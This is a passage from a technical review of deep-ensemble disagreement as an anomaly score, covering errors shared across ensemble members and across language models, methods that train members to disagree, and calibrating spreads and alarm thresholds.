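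Disagreement falls in larger models, but this is less worrying than it looks because the error that the members share falls faster. The share of reducible error that shows up as disagreement starts low, though, and the fitted curves put it at only 13% to 33% for models with a trillion parameters. The highest figure is for pairs of Qwen models from two generations, which differ in more than their seeds.

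These projections extrapolate well beyond most of the measured ensembles and depend on E, whose true value is unknown. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate it at 0.317 nats per byte of text, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The upper end is the lowest loss of any model they tested. Over this range, the projected visible share runs from 10% to 42%. For the public families, the growth in the visible share would reverse only if E were below roughly 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family, so the direction of the trend seems fairly reliable.

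The errors that ensemble disagreement can't detect come from limited capacity, shared training data and imperfect training. A larger network should reduce the errors due to capacity, but it would still learn a mistake that appears throughout the data.

### Does disagreement still find the errors?

An ensemble that reveals only a fifth of the error might still rank inputs well if that fifth is largest where the total error is largest. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth and measured how far the members' predictions were from it at each position in a text. The table shows the share of the variance in this distance (R²) that disagreement and a single model's entropy each explained, using the largest models tested in each public family.

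| Family | Disagreement | Single-model entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 |
| DataDecide | 0.273 | 0.127 |
| Qwen | 0.536 | 0.096 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 |

Disagreement did better than entropy in all four families. This differs from the results on ImageNet, probably because many positions in ordinary text have several reasonable next words, so entropy is often high even when the model has made no mistake. In the character-level models, however, entropy was more accurate than disagreement at every size.

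The measured distance leaves out any error that the stronger model shares with the members. For the Qwen pairs, the stronger model was Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family as one member of each pair. These pairs also had the best result for disagreement. The true relation between disagreement and error may therefore be weaker than it appears in the table.

Disagreement could be several times as high on specialised material, such as chess games, music notation, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, as on web text. So members that share errors can still disagree more on unfamiliar kinds of text. However, this comparison uses averages over whole collections, and a detector has to score one input at a time.

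### Members with a common past

Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so a common shortcut is to train one model part of the way, copy it, and continue each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the cost of this with their character-level models. If the copies separate after a fraction t of the training, the share of disagreement they lose, compared with fully independent members, is approximately

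0.857 × t^0.445

Members that share the first tenth of training before separating disagree about 31% less than fully independent runs, and members that separate halfway disagree 63% less. Most of the difference between members therefore seems to arise early in training. Data order contributes little to disagreement, even in fully independent runs. Giving members different data orders as well as different starting weights increased their disagreement by only about 4% on average.

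Sharing a finished pretrained model reduces disagreement between members more. LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune large models, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Pairs of models trained with LoRA from a checkpoint 125/200 of the way through full training disagreed two to four times less than pairs that updated all their weights from the same checkpoint. By the formula, the LoRA pairs kept only about 8% to 15% of the disagreement between independent models.

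Some studies have found LoRA ensembles to be diverse and well calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that one of these studies compared the ensembles with fine-tuned networks that also shared a pretrained model, so the comparison couldn't show what they had all lost by sharing it.

A uniform loss of disagreement wouldn't harm an anomaly score. But if a shared encoder maps a new kind of input onto a familiar one, the members won't disagree about that input as they should, and lowering the threshold won't fix this. The formula comes from average disagreement in models of at most about 170 million parameters, so it can't show how often this happens or whether the same numbers hold for much larger models.

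### Ensembles of ensembles

Averaging can also hide disagreement, even when the individual networks remain different. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* shows this by dividing networks into groups, averaging the predictions within each group, and measuring the disagreement between groups. As the groups grow, their averages approach the average over every possible seed, so the disagreement approaches zero. In the pressure example, groups of ten would reduce the spread from 0.1 to 0.03 bar but leave the shared error of 3 bar unchanged.

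The lost disagreement remains within the groups. Mutual information over all the networks equals the mutual information between groups plus the average mutual information within them, so anyone who keeps the individual predictions can recover the total. If a single large network behaves like one of these groups, as Kirsch suggests, its internal averaging would hide the within-group disagreement.

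Kirsch divided 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into groups in several ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the AUROC for detecting house numbers from disagreement between groups slowly fell. Kirsch attributes this to the vanishing disagreement, but the number of groups fell at the same time. By the formula given earlier for Gaussian outputs, the relative error of a variance estimate is about 29% with 24 values and 141% with two. The extra noise could explain much of the decline in AUROC.

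Another test kept the number of networks at ten and made each network wider. Disagreement fell for both familiar digits and unfamiliar clothing, but the AUROC for telling them apart improved slightly. This supports the view that disagreement can fall without becoming a worse anomaly score.

Kirsch also cites the theory of very wide networks as a reason to expect disagreement to vanish completely, arguing that infinitely wide networks reach the same function from every seed. This conflicts with the formula from He and colleagues, in which the members of a standard ensemble still disagree at infinite width.

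Kirsch and Ravanbakhsh et al. agree that ensemble members disagree less when the networks are larger. Kirsch concludes that large networks may underestimate their uncertainty, while Ravanbakhsh et al. find that error falls faster than disagreement as networks grow. Both can be right, because disagreement can reflect a growing share of the error while still leaving out most of it.

### Different models, same wrong answers

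Combining models from different companies might avoid shared errors, because such models differ in much more than their seeds. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same answer.

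| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 60% | 33.3% |

The baselines differ because most Hugging Face questions have ten options, while those on Helm have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than the baseline. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but agreement was also high among pairs with neither in common. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

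More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models may be converging. Mistakes in the answer key could cause part of the effect, since two models that correctly answer a mismarked question are counted as sharing an error, and such questions would make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors. Answer-key mistakes wouldn't easily explain the high agreement among weaker models, which get many ordinary questions wrong.

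These shared errors mislead people who use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had a model judge the answers of less accurate models, the judge overestimated their accuracy because it marked as correct any wrong answer it would have given itself. A detector that flags disagreement between two models would miss those answers too.

### How to check for shared error

Shared errors can't be detected from the members' predictions alone, so checking for them requires correct answers. The check should also use inputs that differ from the training data in a known way, because members that share few errors on familiar inputs may share many on unfamiliar ones.

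For a numerical prediction, one can multiply the errors of two members at each input and average the products. Their own errors are independent, so the average estimates

expected product of two members' errors = b² + noise variance

The average product includes the noise because a random error in the measured value affects both members' errors equally. Dividing the average product by one member's mean squared error, which is b² + s² plus the noise variance, gives the share of the squared error that the members have in common. With b = 3, s = 0.1 and little noise, this share is 99.9%. If familiar inputs have similar noise, running the same calculation on them shows how much of the shared error is noise.

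The more usual correlation coefficient can miss an error that all members share, because it first subtracts each member's average error. If every member predicts 3 bar too much on every shifted input, the whole error drops out. Kim and colleagues used a correlation of this general kind for 20 language models that rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors relative to human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. If all the models were also too generous by the same amount, an ordinary correlation coefficient would not show it.

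*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) measures two kinds of joint error. If the true label is "dog", two members that both choose "cat" are in wrong agreement, while members that choose "horse" and "cat" are in wrong disagreement. Each rate is the share of all test inputs on which that error occurs. Dividing the wrong-agreement rate by the sum of the two rates gives the measure that Kim and colleagues used, which depends less on how accurate the members are.

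Hepburn and colleagues compared networks with different starting weights to networks from a single low-loss region. They made the second group by mixing the weights of two networks in different proportions. Those two networks had started from the same point and trained on separate halves of the data. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with the last two columns calculated from their two rates.

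| Network design | Wrong agreement, same region | Wrong agreement, different seeds | Same wrong label when both err, same region | Same wrong label when both err, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.197 | 0.105 | 81% | 56% |
| VGG | 0.196 | 0.112 | 82% | 60% |
| Fully connected | 0.245 | 0.185 | 60% | 47% |

Different seeds clearly help, although mixtures of the same two networks were bound to resemble each other. Even with different seeds, two ResNets that both got an image wrong chose the same wrong label 56% of the time, compared with 11% if they had chosen at random among the nine wrong labels. An average pair of these ResNets gave the same wrong label to 10.5% of the test images, so a score that only compared their labels would have missed all of these errors. Five members would all agree on a wrong label less often than two do.

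If the test images belong to new classes, every label the members predict is wrong, so the check only requires counting how often they agree. This would have immediately revealed the digit classifiers' shared error on the letter I. Listing the agreed errors by type also helps, because a low overall rate can hide one kind of input on which the members almost always agree.

The pump's operators can run the numerical check on the operating condition they left out of training. They need pressure readings from that condition, ideally taken with a second, separately calibrated gauge. If the original sensor reads 0.5 bar too high in both the training log and the test, the members' predictions will match the readings, and the check will not detect the error.

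## Training members to disagree

Changing the random seeds can't remove agreement that comes from the members' design or their data, so several methods create disagreement deliberately. Some give each member a random function that training can't remove. Others reward the members for disagreeing on unlabelled inputs or on hard examples from the training set.

### Fixed random functions

Nothing in an ordinary ensemble forces its members to make different predictions. The pump's outlet pressure is always close to 15 bar, so five networks could each learn to predict about 15 bar for any input and never disagree. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes the same problem for programs that learn by trial and error to collect rewards. If a program hasn't found a reward yet, all its ensemble members may predict zero reward everywhere,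 which leaves no disagreement to guide its exploration.

Their remedy gives member m a second network, pₘ, with random weights that never change. The member predicts gₘ(x) + pₘ(x), and training adjusts only gₘ so that the sum fits the data. Near the training data, gₘ learns to cancel pₘ, but elsewhere it has no examples to learn from.

In the earlier linear example, with one training input (1, 0) and the label 3, weight decay pulled w₂ to zero and removed all disagreement. Suppose each member also adds a fixed function v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ to its output, with its own random v₁ and v₂. If the weight decay is weak, training moves w₁ to about 3 − v₁ and w₂ to zero but can't change v₂. Each member then predicts about 3x₁ + v₂x₂, so the members still disagree wherever x₂ is not zero.

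These members still all predict 30 at (10, 0), but fixed functions that aren't linear would separate them. A member whose fixed function is 0.2 at (1, 0) and 0.5 at (10, 0) predicts 10 × 2.8 + 0.5 = 28.5 at the second point. A member whose function is −0.1 and 0.3 at the same points predicts 10 × 3.1 + 0.3 = 31.3. The shape of the random functions therefore helps determine which inputs get a high score.

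Osband and colleagues prove that for a linear model with Gaussian noise, each member is an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior if it also trains on labels with fresh noise added and has a matching penalty on its weights. They offer this result only as a sanity check for deep networks. In their tests, the fixed functions made a large difference to exploration. When a program had to swing up a pole and balance it, only the ensemble with fixed functions ever earned a positive reward. They did not test anomaly detection.

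*A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) multiplies the fixed function by a scale α, and a higher α means more assumed uncertainty. In the linear example, α scales the standard deviation equally at every input, so it doesn't change the ranking. In a deep network, gₘ must also cancel a larger term when α is large, which could leave some disagreement on familiar inputs.

*The Neural Testbed* (2021) reports that fixed functions were crucial for improving on plain deep ensembles when predicting several outcomes jointly. However, its fixed functions came from the same process that generated the test data. This is an ideal case, since that process is unknown for a real pump. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) instead uses networks based on random waves. It also describes variance starvation, the risk that a model limited to a fixed set of basis functions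 systematically underestimates its uncertainty away from the data.

He and colleagues choose the extra function to remove the mismatch between kernels that keeps a very wide ensemble from having a Bayesian interpretation. The starting functions' kernel lacks the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the weights before the last layer. To supply the missing variation, He and colleagues draw a second set of random weights, set those in the last layer to zero, and multiply the rest by the output's initial sensitivity to each weight. Adding the resulting function to each member gives, in the limit of infinite width and without noise,

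variance at x = Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x)

This is exactly the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with the tangent kernel Θ. But a larger variance than a standard ensemble's doesn't necessarily separate inputs better. In the earlier example with a single training input, the standard variance was 0.20 at a related input and 1 at an unrelated one. If Θ(x, x) is 2 everywhere, the modified ensemble's variances are 2(1 − 0.8²) = 0.72 and 2. Both are higher, but the ratio of the unrelated input's variance to the related input's falls from 5 to 2.8.

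The modification had mixed results. He and colleagues trained ensembles of ten on handwritten digits and tested them on digits and letters together. Among predictions with at least 60% confidence, the modified ensembles' error was over 15% lower than that of standard ensembles, but their error on digits alone was about 0.2% higher. For flight delays, the modified ensembles did slightly worse on data from soon after the training period and better on later data. The two kinds of ensemble showed no clear difference on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. These tests used confidence and entropy, so they don't show how well the disagreement itself ranks inputs.

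### Arbitrary labels for an unlabelled batch

A hospital that diagnoses X-rays automatically collects a new batch every week, and some of the images may show a disease that its classifier has never seen. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, use such a batch to make members disagree, without knowing which images are new. The method has five steps:

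1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Copy it, pick one of the known classes, and give that label to the whole unlabelled batch.
3. Fine-tune the copy on the labelled images and the batch together. Keep the version with the highest accuracy on held-out familiar images.
4. Repeat with a different arbitrary label for each member.
5. Score each new image by the average distance between pairs of members:

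score = 2/(M(M − 1)) Σ_{i<j} ½ Σ_c |pᵢ(c) − pⱼ(c)|

The score is 0 when all the members make the same prediction, and 1 when each is certain of a different class.

Suppose one member's arbitrary label for the batch is "pneumonia". This label is wrong for a healthy X-ray, and many similar images in the labelled set contradict it. Networks tend to learn such isolated wrong labels late in training. No labelled images contradict the arbitrary label for a new disease, so the member learns it early. Stopping training between these two points gives members that agree on the healthy X-ray and disagree on the new disease. If training continues too long, they also disagree on the healthy X-ray, and the detector raises false alarms.

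Țifrea and colleagues prove that such a stopping point exists for a two-layer network when the data form tight clusters of similar size and only a small share of each cluster has wrong labels. In their experiments, the method also worked when there were far fewer new images than familiar ones.

The table compares three-member ensembles trained this way with ordinary deep ensembles of five. Half the images in each unlabelled batch were unfamiliar, and the test images came from the same mixture. The binary classifier is trained to distinguish the labelled set from the unlabelled batch, so it uses the same extra data without training members to disagree. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the FPR@95 as a percentage. Anomalies are the positive class, so the FPR is the share of normal images wrongly flagged.

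| Familiar images; unfamiliar images | Deep ensemble | Binary classifier | Regularized disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers; CIFAR-10 | 0.97, 12% | 1.00, 0% | 0.99, 2% |
| CIFAR-10; house numbers | 0.92, 22% | 1.00, 0% | 1.00, 0% |
| CIFAR-100; house numbers | 0.84, 52% | 1.00, 0% | 1.00, 0% |
| House-number digits 0–4; digits 5–9 | 0.92, 31% | 0.81, 60% | 0.95, 27% |
| Five CIFAR-10 classes; the other five | 0.80, 61% | 0.85, 57% | 0.89, 43% |
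| 50 CIFAR-100 classes; the other 50 | 0.78, 65% | 0.66, 87% | 0.81, 59% |

In the first three rows, the binary classifier is nearly perfect, so the unlabelled batch alone is enough to improve on deep ensembles. Disagreement helps in the last three rows, where the new classes resemble the old ones, but false alarm rates there are still high.

On a collection of medical images, the average AUROC rose from 0.85 for the best earlier method to 0.91. The average includes easy cases, such as telling X-rays from ordinary photographs. A shorter paper on the same method, Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang's *Novel disease detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, reports the results for new diseases separately. The version that averaged 0.91 scored 1.00 on retinal images and 0.72 on side-view chest X-rays. On frontal chest X-rays, the kind of image in the hospital example, it scored 0.50,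 which is no better than chance. If a new disease looks almost like a known condition, its arbitrary label may be as hard to learn as a wrong label on a familiar image, and then no stopping point would separate the two.

The shorter paper also compares disagreement with ensemble entropy as the anomaly score. For ordinary ensembles the two did about equally well, with an average AUROC of 0.86 for disagreement and 0.87 for entropy. For ensembles trained to disagree, disagreement averaged 0.94 and entropy only 0.77. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, entropy scored 0.36 for these ensembles. This is probably because five members that each confidently predict a different class have an ensemble entropy of only log 5, or 1.61 nats, while the entropy for a familiar photograph that could belong to many of the 100 classes can be higher.

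The batch has to contain at least a few examples of whatever is new, and the members need fine-tuning before they can detect it. The method therefore suits a weekly check for a new disease, but not an alarm that must sound the first time a pump's seal fails.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* avoids the need for real unfamiliar data by choosing points near the edge of the training distribution. At each such point, member i pays a penalty for resembling a reference function g:

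penalty = exp(−‖fᵢ(x) − g(x)‖² / 2δ²)

The penalty is 1 when the two predictions are equal, 0.61 when they are δ apart and 0.14 when they are 2δ apart, so moving a member even further away reduces the penalty only slightly. This penalty would work for a numerical prediction such as pressure. But two members can both be far from g and still close to each other, so the method relies on their different seeds to move them in different directions.

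### Disagreement without extra data

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, create disagreement using only the labelled training set. Their method, SED, builds on an earlier one called Agree to Disagree, which needs a separate set of unfamiliar images. For two members that give probabilities p and q to the class that one of them predicts, the earlier method's loss is

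−log [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

The loss is zero if one member gives the class a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, 0.69 if both give it 0.5, and 1.71 if both give it 0.9.

SED applies this loss to the training images and weights each image by its classification loss divided by the square of the average loss in its batch. An image with twice the average loss gets a weight of 1 when the average is 2, and a weight of 4 once training has reduced the average to 0.5. The members therefore learn to disagree mostly on hard images and mostly late in training. To save computation, each step compares one random pair of members, and training updates only the last two layers of a large pretrained network.

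Rubinstein and colleagues also introduce the Predictive Diversity Score (PDS):

PDS = (1/C) Σ_c maxₘ pₘ(c)

If every member is certain, the sum equals the number of different classes they predict. If all members assign the same probabilities, the sum is 1 however uncertain they are, so PDS measures disagreement rather than total uncertainty. With two members, the sum is 1 plus the distance that Țifrea and colleagues use, so the two scores rank inputs identically.

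The table gives AUROCs for ensembles of five, with ordinary ImageNet photographs as the familiar images. "Confidence" means the highest average class probability, and low values count as anomalous.

| Training; score | Weak corruption | Strong corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds; confidence | 0.619 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Different seeds; PDS | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
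| Different training settings; confidence | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| Agree to Disagree; PDS | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| SED; confidence | 0.641 | 0.845 | 0.960 | 0.915 |
| SED; PDS | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

SED with PDS did best on all four, although its lead over Agree to Disagree on new classes is tiny. However, its ensembles were less accurate. The one used for new classes classified 82.9% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 85.5% for different seeds. The one used for corrupted images classified only 1% correctly. Its five members gave five different labels to practically every photograph, familiar or not, so corruption could be detected only from finer differences in their probabilities. Rubinstein and colleagues picked these ensembles by their detection results on the same kinds of images, so the detection figures are probably too high.

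The comparison is also unfair to deep ensembles because the members with different seeds shared a frozen encoder. They differed only in their last two layers, so they gave an average of 1.05 different labels to a familiar photograph and 1.31 to one from iNaturalist. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) says small classifiers on a shared frozen encoder become this similar because they all receive the same features, labels and loss. It adds a training objective that rewards disagreement. Training complete networks still seems worthwhile where possible, since *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) finds that independent networks separate CIFAR-10 from house numbers better than BatchEnsemble, a cheaper method whose members share most of their weights.

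Another approach trains the members to rely on different parts of an image. In *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023) compute a saliency map for each member, which marks the regions that most affect its prediction, and add the average similarity between the maps to the loss. On ImageNet, with the highest average logit as the anomaly score, AUROC for images very different from the training data was 0.858 for an ordinary deep ensemble and 0.860 for the new one. The ordinary ensemble reached 0.827 with its original score, so nearly all of the improvement came from changing the score. The maps helped more on handwritten digits, raising AUROC for images similar to the training data from 0.935 to 0.962 when both ensembles used the same score.

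More varied saliency maps didn't reliably make the predictions more varied. On ImageNet, the correlation between members was 0.938 with saliency training and 0.937 for ordinary ensembles. The score also doesn't measure disagreement, so these results provide little evidence on whether saliency training improves disagreement as an anomaly score.

*Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (2025) encourages large pretrained models to differ in the probabilities they give to less likely classes. Its detection test compares two models on images of house numbers, one trained on CIFAR-100 and the other on house numbers. The CIFAR-100 model is less confident, as expected, but the test doesn't include an ordinary ensemble for comparison, so it doesn't show that the added diversity helped.

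### When diversity does harm

SED lost accuracy, and many other ensembles have also performed worse when trained to disagree. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers with four ways of encouraging or discouraging diversity, one of which used mutual information. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. When diversity was discouraged, 74% of large-network ensembles performed as well as before or better.

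Training members to disagree can hurt an ensemble of large classifiers because they are mostly confident and right. If three members each give the correct class a probability of 0.98, they can only disagree more if at least one of them gets worse. If one drops to 0.60, the average falls to 0.85. Small networks make more mistakes and are less confident, so more of their predictions can improve when the members differ. Ideally, training would add disagreement only where the ensemble is wrong, but it can't identify those inputs in advance. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which disagreement had risen the most.

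These experiments measured accuracy and calibration, not anomaly detection, and SED shows that detection can improve while accuracy collapses. One could therefore use a diversified ensemble only for alarms and an ordinary network for predictions. But extra disagreement on familiar images that the ensemble gets right also makes anomalies harder to detect. This problem applies most directly to methods that push members apart on training data. Țifrea and colleagues' early stopping is meant to prevent such disagreement, and fixed random functions let every member fit the training data.

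Networks that predict a quantity are a partial exception, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues confirm that large regression ensembles can benefit from encouraged diversity. However, *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem that this cancelling creates. The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their variance, so training the members together on the ensemble's error rewards variance. Two members that both predict 15 bar can move to 14 and 16 without changing their average. If they do this at every input, the spread is 1 bar everywhere and can't show which inputs are unusual.

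Joint training also makes classifiers less accurate. Five ResNet-18s reached 62.7% accuracy on ImageNet when trained jointly, compared with 68.1% when trained independently. SED and the saliency method partly guard against this by training each member to fit the labels on its own, but a strong enough reward for disagreement can evidently override that training.

Mixing architectures is safer than training members to disagree, because it needn't make any member worse. Abe and colleagues built over 1,000 ensembles, each with four networks from a pool of 304. When the members were equally good, ensembles with mixed architectures did slightly better than those with a single architecture. But the best ensembles usually contained the best networks, which gave very similar predictions. Mixing therefore helps when several architectures perform about equally well, but it isn't worth adding a weaker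 member to get a mix. Rubinstein and colleagues' results support this for detection. Varying only the training settings raised the AUROC for detecting strong corruption from 0.835 to 0.861, with no loss of accuracy.

Training members on different data can help when the data are additional. Abe and colleagues' review of earlier work finds that encouraging diversity consistently helps only in small networks or with additional training data. Splitting one dataset among the members, like bootstrap resampling, leaves each member with fewer distinct examples to learn from.

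### Which shared errors these methods can reach

Fixed random functions can break agreement that comes from the architecture, as the nonlinear ones did at (10, 0). If they take the raw input, they may also reveal a property that a shared encoder discards. Suppose a new input x′ has the same encoded features as a training input x. The trained part gives the same output for both, so member m's prediction at x′ differs from the training label by pₘ(x′) − pₘ(x), which varies between members. However, the members will also disagree about irrelevant details that the encoder discards.

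By training on an unlabelled batch, the members can learn distinctions that the original labels didn't require, such as the one between cats and dogs in Li and colleagues' test. If the batch contained dogs, the members would need features that separate dogs from cats in order to fit arbitrary labels to the dogs. This works only if the encoder can change during fine-tuning, and only for new classes that appear in the batch.

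SED and saliency training use only familiar images. They can make members rely on different clues when the training images contain several, such as an animal's shape and its fur, but neither method encourages members to learn a clue that doesn't help tell the training classes apart. SED also can't use information that its frozen encoder leaves out. If the networks are too small for the task, making them larger is a better remedy than training them to disagree.

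None of these methods can recover information that preprocessing removed or correct an error shared by all the labels. Members trained on the pressure sensor that read 0.5 bar too high would still learn that error, even if they carry different random functions or training pushes them strongly apart. A member trained on readings from a second, accurate gauge would predict 0.5 bar less than the rest.

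## From a raw score to a calibrated alarm

However the members come to disagree, their disagreement is only a number, and the pump's operators can't decide from a spread of 0.1 bar alone whether to send someone to look. They need to know what the number means in practice. Researchers call a detector "calibrated" when they know this, but they use the word for three different properties:

- Calibrated probabilities match frequencies. Of all the predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% are right.
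- A calibrated spread matches the size of the actual error. Where the members differ by about 0.1 bar, their average is typically off by about 0.1 bar.
- A calibrated alarm has a known false-alarm rate. On normal data it goes off for 1% of the scores, for example.

A detector can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a fifth of all seals are faulty, and every ensemble member gives every seal a 20% chance of being faulty. The probabilities are calibrated, but the spread is always zero, so an alarm based on it would either always go off or never go off. An alarm that draws a random number between 0 and 1 and goes off above 0.99 has a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it also catches only 1% of the anomalies. And even if the spread of five pressure predictions matches their error, the operators still have to count how often the spread exceeds 0.2 bar in normal running.

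### Calibrating the probabilities

The usual remedy for miscalibrated probabilities is temperature scaling. With an ensemble, one can fit a separate scaling constant for each member or a single one that gives the best averaged prediction. Fitting each member separately tends to make the ensemble underconfident, because the highest probability in an average can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities. If every member is 90% accurate and 90% confident on average, the ensemble is at most 90% confident, but it may be 92% accurate.

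Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared fitting the constant separately for each network with fitting it jointly. They tested ensembles of four or eight networks on photographs, graphs, tables and news articles. On CIFAR-10, separate constants improved the single networks' calibration but worsened the ensemble's. A joint constant improved the ensemble on three of the four tasks, often modestly, but could make it worse on the graphs. They recommend fitting the constant jointly.

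They found a similar mismatch with weight decay. On three of the four tasks, the ensemble worked best with weaker weight decay than a single network did. Using the weaker setting reduced the ensemble's error on graphs from 19.2% to 18.5%. It also reduced the error slightly on tables, but the calibration error rose from 0.001 to 0.004, so better predictions don't always come with better calibration.

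Temperature scaling can change which inputs an anomaly detector scores as having the highest disagreement. In an earlier example, two members assigned probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to a class on one input, and 0.99 and 0.89 on another. The mutual information was 0.020 nats for the first input and 0.026 for the second. A temperature of 0.5, which makes predictions more confident, changes these values to 0.076 and 0.005, reversing their order. Anyone who uses temperature scaling should therefore fix the temperature before setting an alarm threshold.

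### Spread against error

Weather forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, then check whether the runs differ by as much as they should. Over many forecasts, they compare the spread of the runs with the error of their average. In a good ensemble, the real weather should look like one more run. If the runs and the truth are independent draws with variance s², the average of M runs has variance s²/M, so

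expected squared error of the average = s² + s²/M

With five runs, the typical error should be about 1.1 (√1.2) times the spread. A much larger error means the ensemble is overconfident.

Nothing in the training of a deep ensemble ensures that it passes this test. Its expected squared error is b² + s²/M plus any measurement noise, where b is the error that all members share. The spread matches the error only if b² and the noise together happen to average s².

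*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* reports a similar test. The study's networks predict the air pressure and friction on the surface of a car, and it divides each error e by the predicted spread σ:

z-RMS = √(average of e²/σ²)

The target z-RMS is 1, and higher values mean that the spread is too small. An ensemble of five networks trained only on cars with a fastback rear had a z-RMS of 3.05 on new fastbacks, and its 95% intervals contained 68% of the values.

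Some of this is noise from having only five members, because e²/σ² becomes huge when the estimated spread happens to be very small. With Gaussian outputs, even a five-member ensemble that passed the forecasters' test perfectly would have a z-RMS of about 1.55. Most of the remaining excess is probably error that the members share, since the simulations that produced the data have no random noise.

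A simple correction is to measure the z-RMS on held-out data and multiply every later spread by it. The researchers did this with 100 held-out fastbacks, separately for pressure and for each of three friction components, and got factors between 2.6 and 3.4. After the correction, the z-RMS on other new fastbacks was 0.99, and the intervals contained 95.4% of the values.

Scaling every spread by a common factor can't improve detection from a single output. A z-RMS of 1 doesn't show that the spread is informative, because a detector that gave every input the same spread, equal to its typical error, would also have a z-RMS of 1. Forecasters therefore also group their forecasts by spread and check that the error is larger in the groups with more spread.

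The scaling factor also depends on the data used to fit it. Suppose the members of the pump's ensemble have a shared error of 0.3 bar and a spread of 0.1 bar on familiar data, so the fitted factor is about 3. If the shared error is 3 bar and the spread is 0.2 bar in a new operating condition, the rescaled spread is 0.6 bar, a fifth of the actual error. The factor stays right only if the error and the spread grow in proportion, and the fitting data contain no information about whether they will.

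The factors still worked well on cars with other rear shapes, where the ensemble's z-RMS was 1.05 for notchbacks and 1.06 for estate cars. But these figures average over all four outputs. For pressure alone, the typical error was 35% larger on estate cars than on fastbacks, while the spread was only 11% larger. In a separate test on aircraft wing sections at unfamiliar angles to the airflow, the z-RMS after rescaling rose to 4.66 for a Gaussian process and 2.05 for a single network with dropout. That test didn't include a deep ensemble, so it's unclear whether one would have done better.

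The notchbacks also show that a well-calibrated spread can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. The ensemble's average spread separated them from fastbacks with an AUROC of only 0.56, compared with 0.88 for estate cars. The pressure errors on notchbacks were only 4% larger than on fastbacks, so a spread that follows the error would rise only slightly.

A factor fitted for one quantity may also be badly wrong for another computed from it. A car's drag is the sum of pressure and friction over its whole surface. When the researchers combined the spreads as if the errors at different points were independent, the drag's uncertainty came out 15 to 22 times smaller than when they computed the drag separately for each member. Each member's deviations evidently have the same sign over large parts of the surface, so they don't cancel. If the operators' alarm uses a total or an average, they should calibrate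 that quantity directly.

### Estimating an error rate without labels

For classifiers, disagreement can approximate the error rate on a whole dataset even when it is a poor indicator of error on any one input. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and counted how often the two predicted different labels. This rate was close to the share of images that each network got wrong, and computing it requires no true labels. The table gives their averages for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

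| What differs between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Data order | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

The match is surprising, because two networks with the same error rate can disagree on any share of the images from zero to twice that rate. With two classes, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong on a share ε of the images and both are wrong on a share a, they disagree on a share 2(ε − a), which equals ε only if a is half of ε. The method therefore relies on the networks sharing half of their errors. If they shared all of them, the estimated error rate would be zero.

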